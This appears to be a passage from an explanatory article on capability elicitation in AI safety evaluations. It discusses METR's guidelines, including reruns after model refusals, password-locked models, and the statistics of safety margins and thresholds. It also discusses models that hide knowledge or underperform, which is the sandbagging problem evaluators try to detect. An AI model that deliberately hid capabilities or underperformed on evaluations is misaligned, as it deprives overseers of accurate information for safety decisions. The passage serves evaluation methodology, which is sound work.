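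METR's elicitation guidelines therefore treat failures differently than an ordinary experiment would. Evaluators first improve the model's performance on a set of development tasks, then run separate test tasks. If a test run fails because the model refuses or a tool crashes, they may fix the problem and run it again, or even count the run as a success, because someone else could easily remove the obstacle. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea, the failure stands. The researcher could not count failed answers as successes in her study. Even in safety work, METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that this rule can lead evaluators to overestimate a model if they wrongly attribute its failures to such obstacles.

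The guidelines also suggest, but do not require, running the whole evaluation on a password-locked model to check that the lock doesn't lower the final score. METR describes its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. It does not appear to have updated the guidelines since March 2024. In August 2026, the online text still included METR's plan to add a figure after a full trial. The guidelines remain in use as a reference. In July 2026, a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, directed readers to METR's example protocol for agent evaluations.

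### A scientific claim and a safety margin

The same result can be too weak to support a scientific claim but strong enough to justify precautions. Suppose a model completes 10 of 100 dangerous tasks without elicitation and 18 with it, succeeding at 14 tasks it had failed and failing 6 it had completed. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −1 to 17 points, so a scientist should not claim that the elicitation worked.

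Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete 25% of the tasks. The interval for the success rate after elicitation runs from about 12% to 27%, so the test has not ruled out a rate of 25%. The developer should add the safeguards or test more tasks, and should also leave a margin for elicitation methods that nobody has tried yet. The size of the margin should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 20 times as bad as adding them unnecessarily, the developer should add them whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%.

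Someone who claims that a model has hidden knowledge therefore has to rule out luck, grading errors and selection, while someone who claims that a model is safe because it lacks an ability has to show that the tests would probably have found the ability if it were there. METR's guidelines accordingly bar evaluators from choosing which runs to exclude or repeat in order to lower a model's score. Evaluators may alter and rerun a task that seems too easy only if there is a clear bug or if people also find it easier than before.

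Safety evaluators still need accurate grading, and they need to compare against models that aren't hiding knowledge. If they accept a wrong answer as correct, they learn nothing from it about what a malicious user could achieve. If their method would raise almost any model's score, they can use the higher score as an estimate of what the model can do, but not as evidence that the model or its developer was hiding anything.
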